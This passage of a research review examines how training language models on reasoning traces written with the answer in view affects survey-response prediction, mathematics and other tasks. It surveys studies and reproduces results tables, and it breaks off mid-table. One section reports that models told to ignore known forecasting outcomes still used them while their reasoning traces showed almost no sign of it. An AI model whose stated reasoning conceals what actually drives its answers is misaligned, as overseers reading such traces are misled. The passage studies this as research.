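The scores would be misleading if researchers also gave the student oracle traces for the people in the test set. The student could then infer the answer from each trace and appear to predict answers that nobody could predict from the profile. Researchers often score explanations by how much they raise a model's accuracy, as in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). If the writer of the explanation knew the answer, this score may also be high only because the explanation gives the answer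 away.

Explanations written without the answer can instead lower accuracy. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), adding explanations a model generated from the question alone reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%.

A similar error can occur during training. Researchers often monitor a model by measuring how well it predicts held-out examples. If these examples contain oracle traces, the model sees a trace that reveals the answer before predicting each one, and its loss on the answers can approach zero even for people who were not in its training data. To measure how well the model predicts those people's answers, researchers have to let it write the traces itself.

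## Do models trained on oracle traces predict people better?

In the survey studies published so far, mostly not. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on their 170 training studies in two ways. One version of each model learned from bare answers, and the other learned from the same answers preceded by GPT-4o-mini's oracle traces. These are the scores on the 40 held-out studies, along with those of the untrained models and of versions trained with DPO:

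| Training | Llama accuracy | Llama distance | Qwen accuracy | Qwen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 70.3% | 0.219 | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| None, asked to reason | 69.8% | 0.174 | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| SFT on bare answers | 69.1% | 0.153 | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| SFT on oracle traces and answers | 67.5% | 0.165 | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO | 72.6% | 0.185 | 74.0% | 0.181 |

Adding the traces raised the Wasserstein distance by 0.012 for Llama and 0.013 for Qwen, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 1.9 points, compared with SFT on bare answers. Each figure comes from a single run, but the changes were similar for the two models, which differ in size.

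SFT on oracle traces lowered accuracy and also made the predictions match the group's answers less closely. SFT on bare answers lowered accuracy too, but it brought the predictions much closer to the group's answers. A drop in accuracy alone would be hard to interpret, because matching the spread of a group's answers often lowers accuracy.

Training on the traces also added little to what the models could already do. Compared with asking the untrained Qwen to reason, training it on oracle traces improved the distance by 0.002 but lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Llama's distance improved by 0.009, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

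DPO was the only training method that made individual predictions more accurate than the untrained models' direct answers. But its distances were worse than those of the untrained models when they were asked to reason.

Kolluri and colleagues also scored demographic subgroups separately, but only for the Llama model trained on answers alone. The distance between its predictions and the human answers fell by 28.5% on average across the demographic categories, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted subgroups shrank by 10.6%. They don't report subgroup results for a model trained on traces, so it's unclear whether it would keep these gains.

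### New conditions and questions in known studies

The traces did better when the model had seen other parts of the same study. Kolluri and colleagues took studies with at least four conditions, trained Llama on 75% of the conditions and tested it on the rest. They did the same with outcome questions.

| Training | New conditions, accuracy | New conditions, distance | New questions, accuracy | New questions, distance |
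|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 71.0% | 0.219 | 71.7% | 0.224 |
| SFT on bare answers | 74.2% | 0.077 | 71.7% | 0.125 |
| SFT on oracle traces and answers | 71.9% | 0.063 | 69.9% | 0.114 |
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.208 | 72.6% | 0.225 |

In both tests, the traces brought the predictions closer to the group's answers but made them less accurate for individuals. Kolluri and colleagues found much the same when they held out participants. The traces improved the match with the group in studies the model had trained on but helped little in new ones. Scores stopped improving once the model had trained on about 10% of the participants, so more traces from the same studies probably wouldn't have helped.

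The way Kolluri and colleagues sampled the predictions may explain part of this pattern. They used a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model that answers directly give the most common answer of the ten men with one profile too often. Suppose instead that a model reasons first and settles its answer in two steps. An early word determines whether the man will answer 0 and, if not, a later word determines whether he will answer 1 or 2. The temperature doesn't affect the early choice, because it is 50-50, but it changes the later choice from 40-60 to about 34-66.

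| Prediction for the ten men | Shares of 0, 1 and 2 | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0 | 54.0% |
| Direct answer, temperature 0.6 | 61%, 13%, 26% | 0.07 | 54.8% |
| Two-step trace, temperature 0.6 | 50%, 17%, 33% | 0.02 | 53.4% |

The trace improves the distance but lowers accuracy, although both models learned exactly the same shares. This could also explain why the traces didn't improve the distance in new studies, where the Llama model trained on bare answers already had about the right spread, with a standard deviation of 0.195 against 0.192 for the human answers.

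This explanation remains a guess, because the effect depends on the order of the steps. If the early word instead settled whether the man would answer 2, where one option is much more likely than the other, the trace would narrow the spread of answers more than answering directly does. Sampling both models at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the difference comes from the temperature setting.

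### Exaggerating the majority

Liu and colleagues also found that models trained to reason stayed closer to the mix of opinions in their training data. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, they built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set, once to answer directly and once to reason first. Every model started with SFT, and some then went through DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Liu and colleagues then counted how often the models' answers matched each group's most common answer.

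Models that answered directly exaggerated the majority. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, typically well over 70% of the model's answers would be Democratic. After SFT alone, the excess averaged 13 to 17 points out of a possible 25, depending on the model and the pair of groups. Models that reasoned first stayed close to the proportions in the training data. These results are for questions the models had seen in other wordings. On new questions, the training mix had less effect, and reasoning reduced that effect further.

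Part of the exaggeration comes from how Liu and colleagues recorded the direct answers. They took the option with the highest probability, so a model that had learned a 70-30 split perfectly would give the majority's answer every time. When they compared full probability distributions instead, the exaggeration shrank, most of all after SFT, but it didn't disappear.

When a model reasons first, the trace determines its choice before it reaches the options. Liu and colleagues measured the models' confidence on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities, to 1, for certainty. After SFT on evenly mixed data, confidence fell below 0.25 when the models answered directly. When they wrote a trace first, it was close to 1 whatever the mix. This would be expected if training on traces that reveal the answer moves a model's uncertainty from the answer into the trace.

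The result is encouraging for simulating populations, but it isn't evidence of better predictions about people. The prompts contained no profile or group label, so the models couldn't learn who holds which opinion. The score also counts matches across questions, so a model that always gives the Democratic answer to 70% of the questions and the Republican answer to the other 30% would get a perfect score for a 70-30 mix, even though its answer to any single question never varies.

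### Predicting a group's most common answer

Zhang and colleagues compared the same two kinds of SFT on OpinionQA, where the model picks a group's most common answer, and Value Kaleidoscope, where it judges whether a value such as autonomy supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the synthetic traces and had the answer for some, possibly all, of them. For Value Kaleidoscope, they also trained on the dataset's own justifications, which they describe as human-written. The table gives accuracy, with balanced accuracy in brackets, which weights each answer label equally however common it is.

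| Dataset and model | SFT on bare answers | SFT on synthetic traces | SFT on human-written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.7 (67.5) | 65.8 (64.2) | Not available |
| OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4 (60.5) | 66.1 (65.6) | Not available |
| Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | 77.1 (66.2) | 76.9 (67.6) | 78.7 (68.3) |
| Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8 (67.8) | 76.1 (68.1) | 79.4 (69.7) |

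Models trained on synthetic traces were always less accurate than those trained on bare answers, but their balanced accuracy was higher in three of the four cases. Zhang and colleagues' statement that the trace-trained models always did worse is therefore true only of accuracy. On Value Kaleidoscope, the higher balanced accuracy suggests that the traces made the models less likely to pick the most common verdict. Qwen's five-point gain in balanced accuracy on OpinionQA is harder to interpret because the model answers with an option letter there, and the gain may only mean that it became less biased toward certain letters.

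The human-written reasons raised accuracy by 1.6 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen, and both gains were statistically significant. People who justify a verdict presumably already know it, so training on reasons written with the answer in view can help. But a verdict on Value Kaleidoscope follows fairly closely from the value and the action, whereas a respondent's answer doesn't follow from their profile.

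Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the trained models' traces matched their final answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 traces with the questions but not the group labels, and had it pick the option that each trace best supported. On OpinionQA, its pick matched the model's answer in 94.6% of cases for Llama trained on synthetic traces, compared with 79.1% for untrained Llama.

The 94.6% score measures how often a reader's guess from the student's trace matches the student's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It doesn't measure leakage, because the student wrote these traces without seeing the group's real answer. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% with no training on traces. A test for leakage would have to compare a reader's guesses from GPT-4.1 Mini's training traces with the groups' real answers.

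### When the model sees the same person again

Oracle traces have worked better outside surveys. Lu and colleagues trained models to predict Amazon shoppers' next actions, with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of those actions. The explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 16.67% to 17.26% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 14.17% to 15.84% for Mistral 7B and from 9.31% to 15.77% for Llama 3.2 3B. On the OPeRA dataset, Qwen's share rose from 32.04% to 35.14%. Predictions of whether a session would end in a purchase also improved.

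However, these gains may not come only from training on the traces. At test time, the prompt also included explanations of each earlier action in the session, which Claude had written after seeing what the shopper did. Lu and colleagues gave the comparison models no traces in either training or testing, so their results don't separate the effect of training on traces from the effect of reading them at test time.

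*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) used oracle traces, without training on them, to predict what a particular person, such as a Supreme Court justice or a podcast host, would say next in a conversation. The prompt contained earlier remarks by that person, each with an oracle trace. For each remark, a model wrote four traces. *Recon* tested how well another prompt could reconstruct the remark from the conversation and each trace, and kept the best trace.

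Qwen3-8B's predictions with the selected traces beat those made with ordinary oracle traces in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was 53.5%. The advantage is small, and Qwen's win rate fell to 52.1% when a model from a different company judged the predictions.

They illustrate the idea with someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" would fit an order of water equally well, while "I like orange juice" explains the choice. The second trace is better, but it also reveals more of the answer. That extra information is useful for predicting the same person's next order, because the first order is real evidence about their tastes. But when Zhu and colleagues used one justice's remarks and traces to predict another justice, the selected traces won only 49.0% of comparisons, down from 61.3%.

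The models that Kolluri and colleagues trained can't benefit in this way. Their test prompts contain only a demographic profile and a question, so what a model learns from a training trace about one conservative car buyer helps only if it also holds for other people with similar profiles.

### Leakage, a weak writer or too many words?

Leakage could explain why the traces hurt in new studies. A reason that GPT-4o-mini invented to explain someone's reaction to an electric car may not help with a question about schools, though it could still help the student reproduce the mix of answers to other questions about the car. But answer-blind traces could also contain reasons that don't carry over, so leakage isn't the only possible explanation for the difference between new and known studies. A student that learned perfectly from leaky traces would still predict the right share of people giving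 each answer.

The model that wrote the traces may also have been too weak. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to simulate shoppers, argues that SFT on synthetic traces can only be as good as the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Kolluri and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini over GPT-4o to save money. They expected little difference in quality because the model writing the traces sees the answer, but they didn't test this.

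Zhang and colleagues' results weakly suggest such a ceiling. The students trained on synthetic traces all scored within half a point of GPT-4.1's accuracy without training, which was 66.3% on OpinionQA and 76.5% on Value Kaleidoscope. This may be a coincidence, because GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the traces, not GPT-4.1, and on OpinionQA the students' balanced accuracy was at least 15 points higher than GPT-4.1's. Lu and colleagues' results rule out a strict ceiling on prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted only 9.72% of shoppers' actions, and all three students trained on its explanations did much better.

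Zhang and colleagues favor a different explanation, which is that the answer counts for too little during training. SFT averages the loss over every token the student has to produce, so

weight of the answer = answer tokens ÷ (trace tokens + answer tokens)

The synthetic traces were often 100 to 200 tokens long. A one-token answer after a 150-token trace has a weight of 0.7%, compared with 100% for a bare answer. The human-written reasons had only 20 to 40 tokens, which gives the answer a weight of about 3% and might explain why they helped. But they also differ from the synthetic traces in authorship and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

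*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests the same cause for a similar loss in models trained to solve game puzzles. Models trained with traces were less likely to find the right moves on their first attempt than models trained on the moves alone, but the larger models trained with traces were more likely to find them at least once in sixteen attempts. This resembles Kolluri and colleagues' results in known studies, where traces worsened single predictions but improved the overall range of predictions. However, the training omitted a planned adjustment for longer texts, and this may also have held back the models that wrote traces.

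The blind-reader test suggests that the weight of the answer tokens isn't the main problem on OpinionQA. Llama trained on synthetic traces got 34.2% of the items wrong, but its trace and answer disagreed in only 5.4% of the sampled cases. So at least five in six of its mistakes came after a trace that already supported the wrong option, and giving the answer tokens more weight would do little to fix them.

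A broader version of the explanation remains plausible, because the few words that determine which answer a trace favors also make up only a small part of what the student is trained on. Leakage would make this worse, since the student learns almost nothing more from an answer that is already obvious from the trace.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how much of the loss comes from showing the writer the answer. That would require training the same student on oracle traces and on answer-blind traces, both written by the same model for the same records and at the same length. Kolluri and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues used only oracle traces for SFT, and Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for traces written before and after GPT-4.1 Mini saw the answer.

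Zhu and colleagues come fairly close to testing this. They also trained a model to write its reasoning and a reply from the conversation alone, rewarding replies that resembled the real one. Its traces won only 38.4% of comparisons against ordinary oracle traces. But this model had extra training that the oracle writer did not, and the traces served as examples in a prompt, not as training data.

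*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) had the same models explain how persuasive people found an image, with and without seeing the human rating. For two of the models, Gemma and LLaVA, the two kinds of explanation scored about 90% on a measure of similarity in meaning, although their wording overlapped much less. The comparison includes only cases where the model had guessed the rating correctly without seeing it, which is where seeing it should matter least. The similarity scores also don't show whether a student model would learn equally well from both kinds of explanation.

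In mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained student models on both kinds of trace, and the models trained on traces written with the answer in view did worse.

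## What happens when only the writer's view of the answer is changed?

The controlled tests all come from outside survey research. The most careful one uses mathematics problems, and the others use chatbot requests, medical cases, forecasting questions and questions about documents. In mathematics, student models did much worse when the writer saw the answer and had to produce reasoning that reached it. But most of the drop came from how the request was worded, and there was no drop on multiple-choice tests, which look more like surveys.

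### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both writer and student, and gave it each problem under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem and asked for a derivation. The other also contained the correct answer and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it. They sampled two traces per prompt and kept the first that ended in the correct answer. They dropped every problem for which either prompt produced no correct trace, which left 935 problems, each with one answer-blind trace and one oracle trace.

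They then trained two fresh copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of traces. Neither copy ever had an answer in its prompt. The table gives their accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on oracle traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
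| Minerva (university science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The loss on MATH-500 was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in all three runs. It was zero on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest.

Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so it had little room to improve. Training on answer-blind traces did not raise its score, and training on oracle traces lowered it. The weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6% to 89.7% with answer-blind traces but only to 82.4% with oracle traces, less than a third of the gain.

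The oracle traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether length caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of the oracle trace for the same problem, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, so length wasn't the cause.

Part of the loss arose because the student trained on oracle traces gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It had learned from short traces, but it wrote longer ones than the other student when it had to find the answer itself. On problems that both students answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

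### Stating the answer early

Oracle traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the text much more often than answer-blind traces did, and the student trained on oracle traces also answered early more often. On MATH-500, 48.7% of its traces stated the final answer that early, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind traces. The student trained on oracle traces was not given the answers to these problems, so its early answers were guesses.

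These figures could partly reflect which problems each student found hard. On 387 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. The student trained on oracle traces wrote more, so a fifth of its trace covered more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

To find out whether the early answers did the damage, they divided the 935 oracle traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. Problems with early answers might simply be different problems, so they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

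| Traces used for training | Problems where the oracle trace states the answer early | The other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 64.2% | 86.2% |
| Answer-blind | 94.0% | 94.8% |

The two groups of problems were equally good training material when the traces were answer-blind. With oracle traces, the early-answer group lowered performance by 21.2 points more than the other group in this run, and by 16.9 points more on average over three runs. Oracle traces without an early answer still lowered performance by 8.6 points, so removing the early-answer traces prevents only part of the loss.

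Lee and colleagues also edited the 438 early-answer traces, deleting only the line in each that first stated the answer, which raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. The writer had also seen the answer when producing the rest of each trace, but that text lowered the score much less.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly describes how models that expand an expert's solution into a longer trace often force the derivation toward a result they were given.

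Seeing the answer affects some models' writing more than others'. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models, each trained on its own traces, and the losses ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Models that moved the answer earlier in the trace when they could see it tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.96 between the size of the shift and the loss. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the smallest loss and hardly changed where it stated the answer.

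The harm also occurred when the writer and student models came from different companies. Oracle traces by an NVIDIA model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 points, and those by a GLM model lowered it by 10.2. This matters for SocSci210, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the traces for Llama and Qwen students. But nobody has measured how seeing an answer in this way changes GPT-4o-mini's traces, and all eight models write traces of thousands of words, rather than the five sentences used in SocSci210.

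Mixing the two kinds of trace reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In a version of STaR's procedure, Lee and colleagues kept the correct answer-blind traces and added oracle traces for the problems the model had failed. Oracle traces made up 45.8% of the training set, and adding them lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points. Zhang and colleagues' two-stage recipe for OpinionQA has the same structure.

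### Which instructions reduce the harm?

In the main experiment, the prompt for oracle traces gives the writer both the answer and an instruction to reach it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer always in the prompt | MATH-500 accuracy of the student | Loss compared with answer-blind traces |
|---|---|---|
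| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Use the answer as a final check | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| No request to use the answer | 94.3% | 0.7 |

So in mathematics, showing the writer the answer does little harm unless the writer also has to work toward it. The last two losses may be slightly too low, because Lee and colleagues trained those students with a memory-saving method. Compared with one answer-blind student trained with the same method, which scored 96.2%, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, which are still small.

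However, the experiment includes only problems that Qwen3-8B had solved without the answer in at least one of two attempts. The writer could therefore follow an instruction to set the answer aside, because it could reach the answer by solving the problem. A writer explaining why a conservative Texan voted for Clinton has no way to reach that answer without being told it.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of telling the writer to hide the answer. They used requests from a public chatbot site, each paired with a polished reply, and had models write reasoning that could have led to the reply. Their plain prompt asks for an explanation that leads from the question to the solution, so it resembles the most harmful instruction in Lee and colleagues' test. A second prompt adds, three times, that the explanation must not reveal or hint at the solution. A third threatens the model with severe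 punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" if anything leaks.

They scored the traces on the three anchoring measures, rescaled so that answer-blind traces score about 0 and a typical oracle trace about 50. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, hiding the answer lowered the overlap in wording from 41.9 to 40.2 but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the trace is for a model to predict when it is given the answer. The threat made little further difference.

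Peng and colleagues compare this to asking someone not to think of a white bear, because the writer has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. They haven't checked this by looking inside the models, and the explanation may be simpler. Knowing the answer also reveals which words the writer has to avoid, and that alone makes the next word easier to guess.

The effect is also uncertain. With Qwen3-8B as the writer, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and an earlier measure that Peng and colleagues have since abandoned showed no reliable increase. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answer changed the wording a little and left the trace about as dependent on the answer as before.

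### Planning the steps before writing

In Peng and colleagues' own method, the writer still sees the answer but first produces a skeleton to follow, which is a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and a short description that leaves out the result. For example, a step may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then turns the skeleton into a full trace, with one paragraph per step.

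In a stronger version, they first fine-tune the writer on examples of skeletons and matching traces. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on 100,000 traces of each kind, all written by versions of the much larger Qwen3-235B. ArenaHard scores replies to difficult user requests, MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 multiple-choice science questions.

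| How the writer produced the traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| Explanation that hides the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| The same, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 |

Hiding the answer helped a little with single requests but hurt in long conversations. Skeletons helped on all three tests and lowered all three anchoring scores.

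A smaller comparison, with 16,000 requests, includes answer-blind traces. Students trained on them scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, compared with 44.0 for plain explanations, 48.2 for skeletons and 55.1 for skeletons from a fine-tuned writer. The four ranked in the same order when a different model wrote the traces. So a writer that sees the answer can produce better training traces than one that doesn't, at least for chatbot replies. But the answer-blind traces appear to have led to the model's own replies instead of the polished ones, and the fine-tuned writer had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

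A skeleton might help less with surveys. In the car trace that Kolluri and colleagues published, much of the leakage comes from which considerations appear. A skeleton for that trace could be "relate ideology to the product, weigh the price, consider views on climate". It gives no verdict, but it leaves out the car's acceleration and fuel savings. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the list of steps can reveal the answer if the right steps depend on it.

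### Can a model act as if it didn't know?

Kolluri and colleagues ask their writer to proceed as if the respondent's choice were still unknown. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested a similar request on 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions from the website Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the training cutoffs of all nine models tested, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 were settled after all nine cutoffs. For both sets, the researchers prompted the models to use only what was known before January 1, 2023.

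If the models could do this, they would forecast both sets equally well. But they did much better on the older questions, whose outcomes they had probably seen. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard, with an average squared error of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the older questions weren't simply easier.

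The reasoning showed little sign of this. When the models had to reason before forecasting, more than 98% of their traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Models trained to reason had slightly fewer traces with such references, but their remaining advantage was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other models. A researcher who checked the traces for these references would therefore have put more trust in the models with the larger remaining advantage.

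This study measures the forecasts and doesn't test what a student model would learn from the traces. The models also had to ignore something they learned in training, while the SocSci210 writer has the answer in its prompt. It's unclear which is harder to ignore.

### Where the SocSci210 prompt fits

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues' writer could ignore the answer because it could solve the problems by itself. The forecasting models could not calculate whether a ceasefire would hold, so what they remembered still affected their forecasts. Peng and colleagues asked the writer to hide the answer but also to explain it, and the request to explain caused the harm in mathematics.

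The SocSci210 prompt combines several of these instructions, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Part of the SocSci210 prompt | Closest instruction tested elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how and why the person responded as they did | Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | Student lost 16.2 points in mathematics |
| Use the answer only for verification | Use the answer as a final check | Student lost 1.3 points in mathematics |
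| Don't quote or paraphrase the answer | Don't reveal or hint at the solution | Slightly less overlap in wording, no reliable drop in dependence on the answer |
| Write as if the choice were unknown | Use only knowledge from before a cutoff date | About half of the advantage from knowing the outcome remained |

The dominant part probably depends on how common the respondent's answer was for their profile. Traces for respondents with unusual answers are likely to be the most similar to the harmful kind, and a check of typical traces could miss them.

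### Students that learn from wrong traces

There is also evidence that the content of a trace matters less than this suggests. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on traces that were deliberately wrong but followed by the right answer. One of their datasets, CoTemp QA, contains questions about events that overlap in time, such as where else a man worked while he was employed at a university from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace names the type of overlap and quotes the relevant fact, here that he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace names the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant fact, such as a job he held in 1959.

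The table shows the percentage of correct final answers after each kind of training. The other two datasets contain questions about web passages (MARCO) and short artificial stories (bAbI).

| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
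| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Wrong traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. In one example, a student quoted the irrelevant job from 1959 and then correctly named the museum. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the students learned the format of the traces and ignored their content.

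This doesn't show that oracle traces are harmless. A randomly chosen wrong fact barely helps predict the answer that follows it, so the student learns to find the answer in the question. But an oracle trace predicts the answer very well, so the student learns to rely on the trace, even though the student has to write its own traces at test time.

Some results also favor traces written with the answer in view. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. They trained one version only on traces that Qwen3-8B had written itself and that ended correctly, and another on a STaR-style set that also included rationalizations, which are traces written with the answer in view. The version trained with rationalizations got 51.0% of the answers exactly right, compared with 42.6% for the other, and also did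 better on two similar tests. It did worse on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts, scoring 58.7% against 62.7%.

The two training sets differed in which questions they covered, as well as in whether the writer saw the answer. Untrained Qwen3-8B answered 34.2% of such questions correctly, so a set limited to its own correct traces leaves out many of the hard questions, while a set with rationalizations includes them. Training on the answers alone scored 56.2% on the original test, higher than training on either kind of trace. Kolluri and colleagues found a similar result.

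### Would the same harm appear in surveys?

The best reason to doubt it is that Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the student trained on answer-blind traces scored 37.6% and the one trained on oracle traces scored 40.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0% respectively. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Lee and colleagues explain that these tests require choosing an option instead of deriving a result, so the bad habit does little harm. A survey prediction is also a choice among options. A student that writes five sentences is also unlikely to reach its length limit before it answers, which was part of the problem in mathematics.

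But these students had learned from mathematics traces, not from traces about multiple-choice questions. The result therefore shows only that a habit learned from mathematics did no measurable harm on a different kind of test. Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on traces whose writer had seen the correct option, and this result doesn't cover that case.

The test may also have been insensitive. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond for Lee and colleagues but 58.1% for Peng and colleagues, so Lee and colleagues' setup may have made less use of the model's reasoning. In Peng and colleagues' setup, training on plain explanations lowered the score to 49.5%. However, they did not run this test on a student trained on answer-blind traces, and training on chatbot requests might have lowered the score anyway.

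The problem could also be worse for surveys than for multiple-choice science tests, because a respondent's answer, unlike a correct option, can't be worked out from the prompt. The rare-disease study by Singh and colleagues is somewhat closer to surveys, since its student has to pick a label from incomplete evidence. They instructed the writer to save the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning, but the student still learned to announce a "ground truth" it didn't have. When the announcement was wrong, the student repeated the wrong disease as its final diagnosis 74.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 2.7% in those cases and 20.5% in cases without an announcement.

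Those cases were also harder. A student trained on filtered traces, without the announcements, got about 11% of them right. So the habit seems to account for about 8 of the 18 points, and the difficulty of the cases for the rest. Over all cases, filtering raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. A student trained to predict survey answers could make the same kind of mistake by stating, say, that a person is skeptical about climate change and then choosing an answer to match. But Singh and colleagues had no student trained on answer-blind traces either, so they couldn't measure how showing the writer the diagnosis affected accuracy overall.

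The survey results make a loss as large as the one in mathematics unlikely. Llama scored 67.5% on Kolluri and colleagues' held-out studies after training on oracle traces. If showing the writer the answer had lowered accuracy by 16 points here too, training on answer-blind traces would have given almost 84%. That is higher than the roughly 82% accuracy with which people in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced their own answers, and far above anything Kolluri and colleagues achieved by other means. Their results are consistent with a loss of one or two points, or with no loss.

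None of these experiments measures how well predictions match the spread of a group's answers. In mathematics, every problem has one correct answer, and a student that commits early to a guess is wrong more often. A survey student that commits early could still predict the share of the group that gives each answer, provided its guesses vary for the same profile. Oracle traces could therefore lower individual accuracy without harming distributional alignment.

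## Can a model learn to reason about respondents without the trace writer seeing the answer?

Yes, and researchers have used two methods. In both, a model writes traces from the question and any profile it has of the respondent, and the recorded answer is used only afterwards, to check the trace's final answer. Filtering keeps the traces that end in the recorded answer and uses them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model whenever its trace ends in the recorded answer. The model can't fit its reasons to a recorded answer it hasn't seen, but both methods can favor common answers over unusual ones.

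### Keeping only the traces that match

Ma and colleagues used filtering to prepare a model for RLVR. They took 60,000 records from OpinionQA and had Qwen3-4B write four traces for each, all ending in an answer. For each record, they kept the first trace whose answer matched the respondent's, if there was one. This gave them 33,045 training examples, or 55% of the records.

As with STaR's filter, lucky guesses also pass:

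chance of keeping a record = 1 − (1 − chance of a match on one try)^(number of tries)

A model that guesses at random among five options matches the respondent's answer one time in five. With four tries per record, the filter would keep 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the records. For yes-or-no questions, it would keep 94%.

Qwen3-4B's four tries at each record probably resembled one another. Before training, the model matched about 40% of other respondents' answers to the same questions. At that rate, four independent tries would have produced at least one match for 87% of the records, but only 55% had one. Unreadable answers may explain some of the gap, since the 40% figure excludes them. The rest suggests that the model often repeated its answer for the same person, so the filter mostly kept people whose answers matched the model's usual prediction.

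This filtering skews the training data. Of the ten men who share one profile, 50% answered 0, 20% answered 1 and 30% answered 2. Suppose 80% of a model's traces for this profile lead to 0, 5% to 1 and 15% to 2. The filter keeps nearly every man who answered 0 but fewer than one in five of those who answered 1. The table shows what remains after different numbers of tries.

| Tries per record | Shares of 0, 1 and 2 among kept records | Records kept | Records kept from a blind guesser with five options |
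|---|---|---|---|
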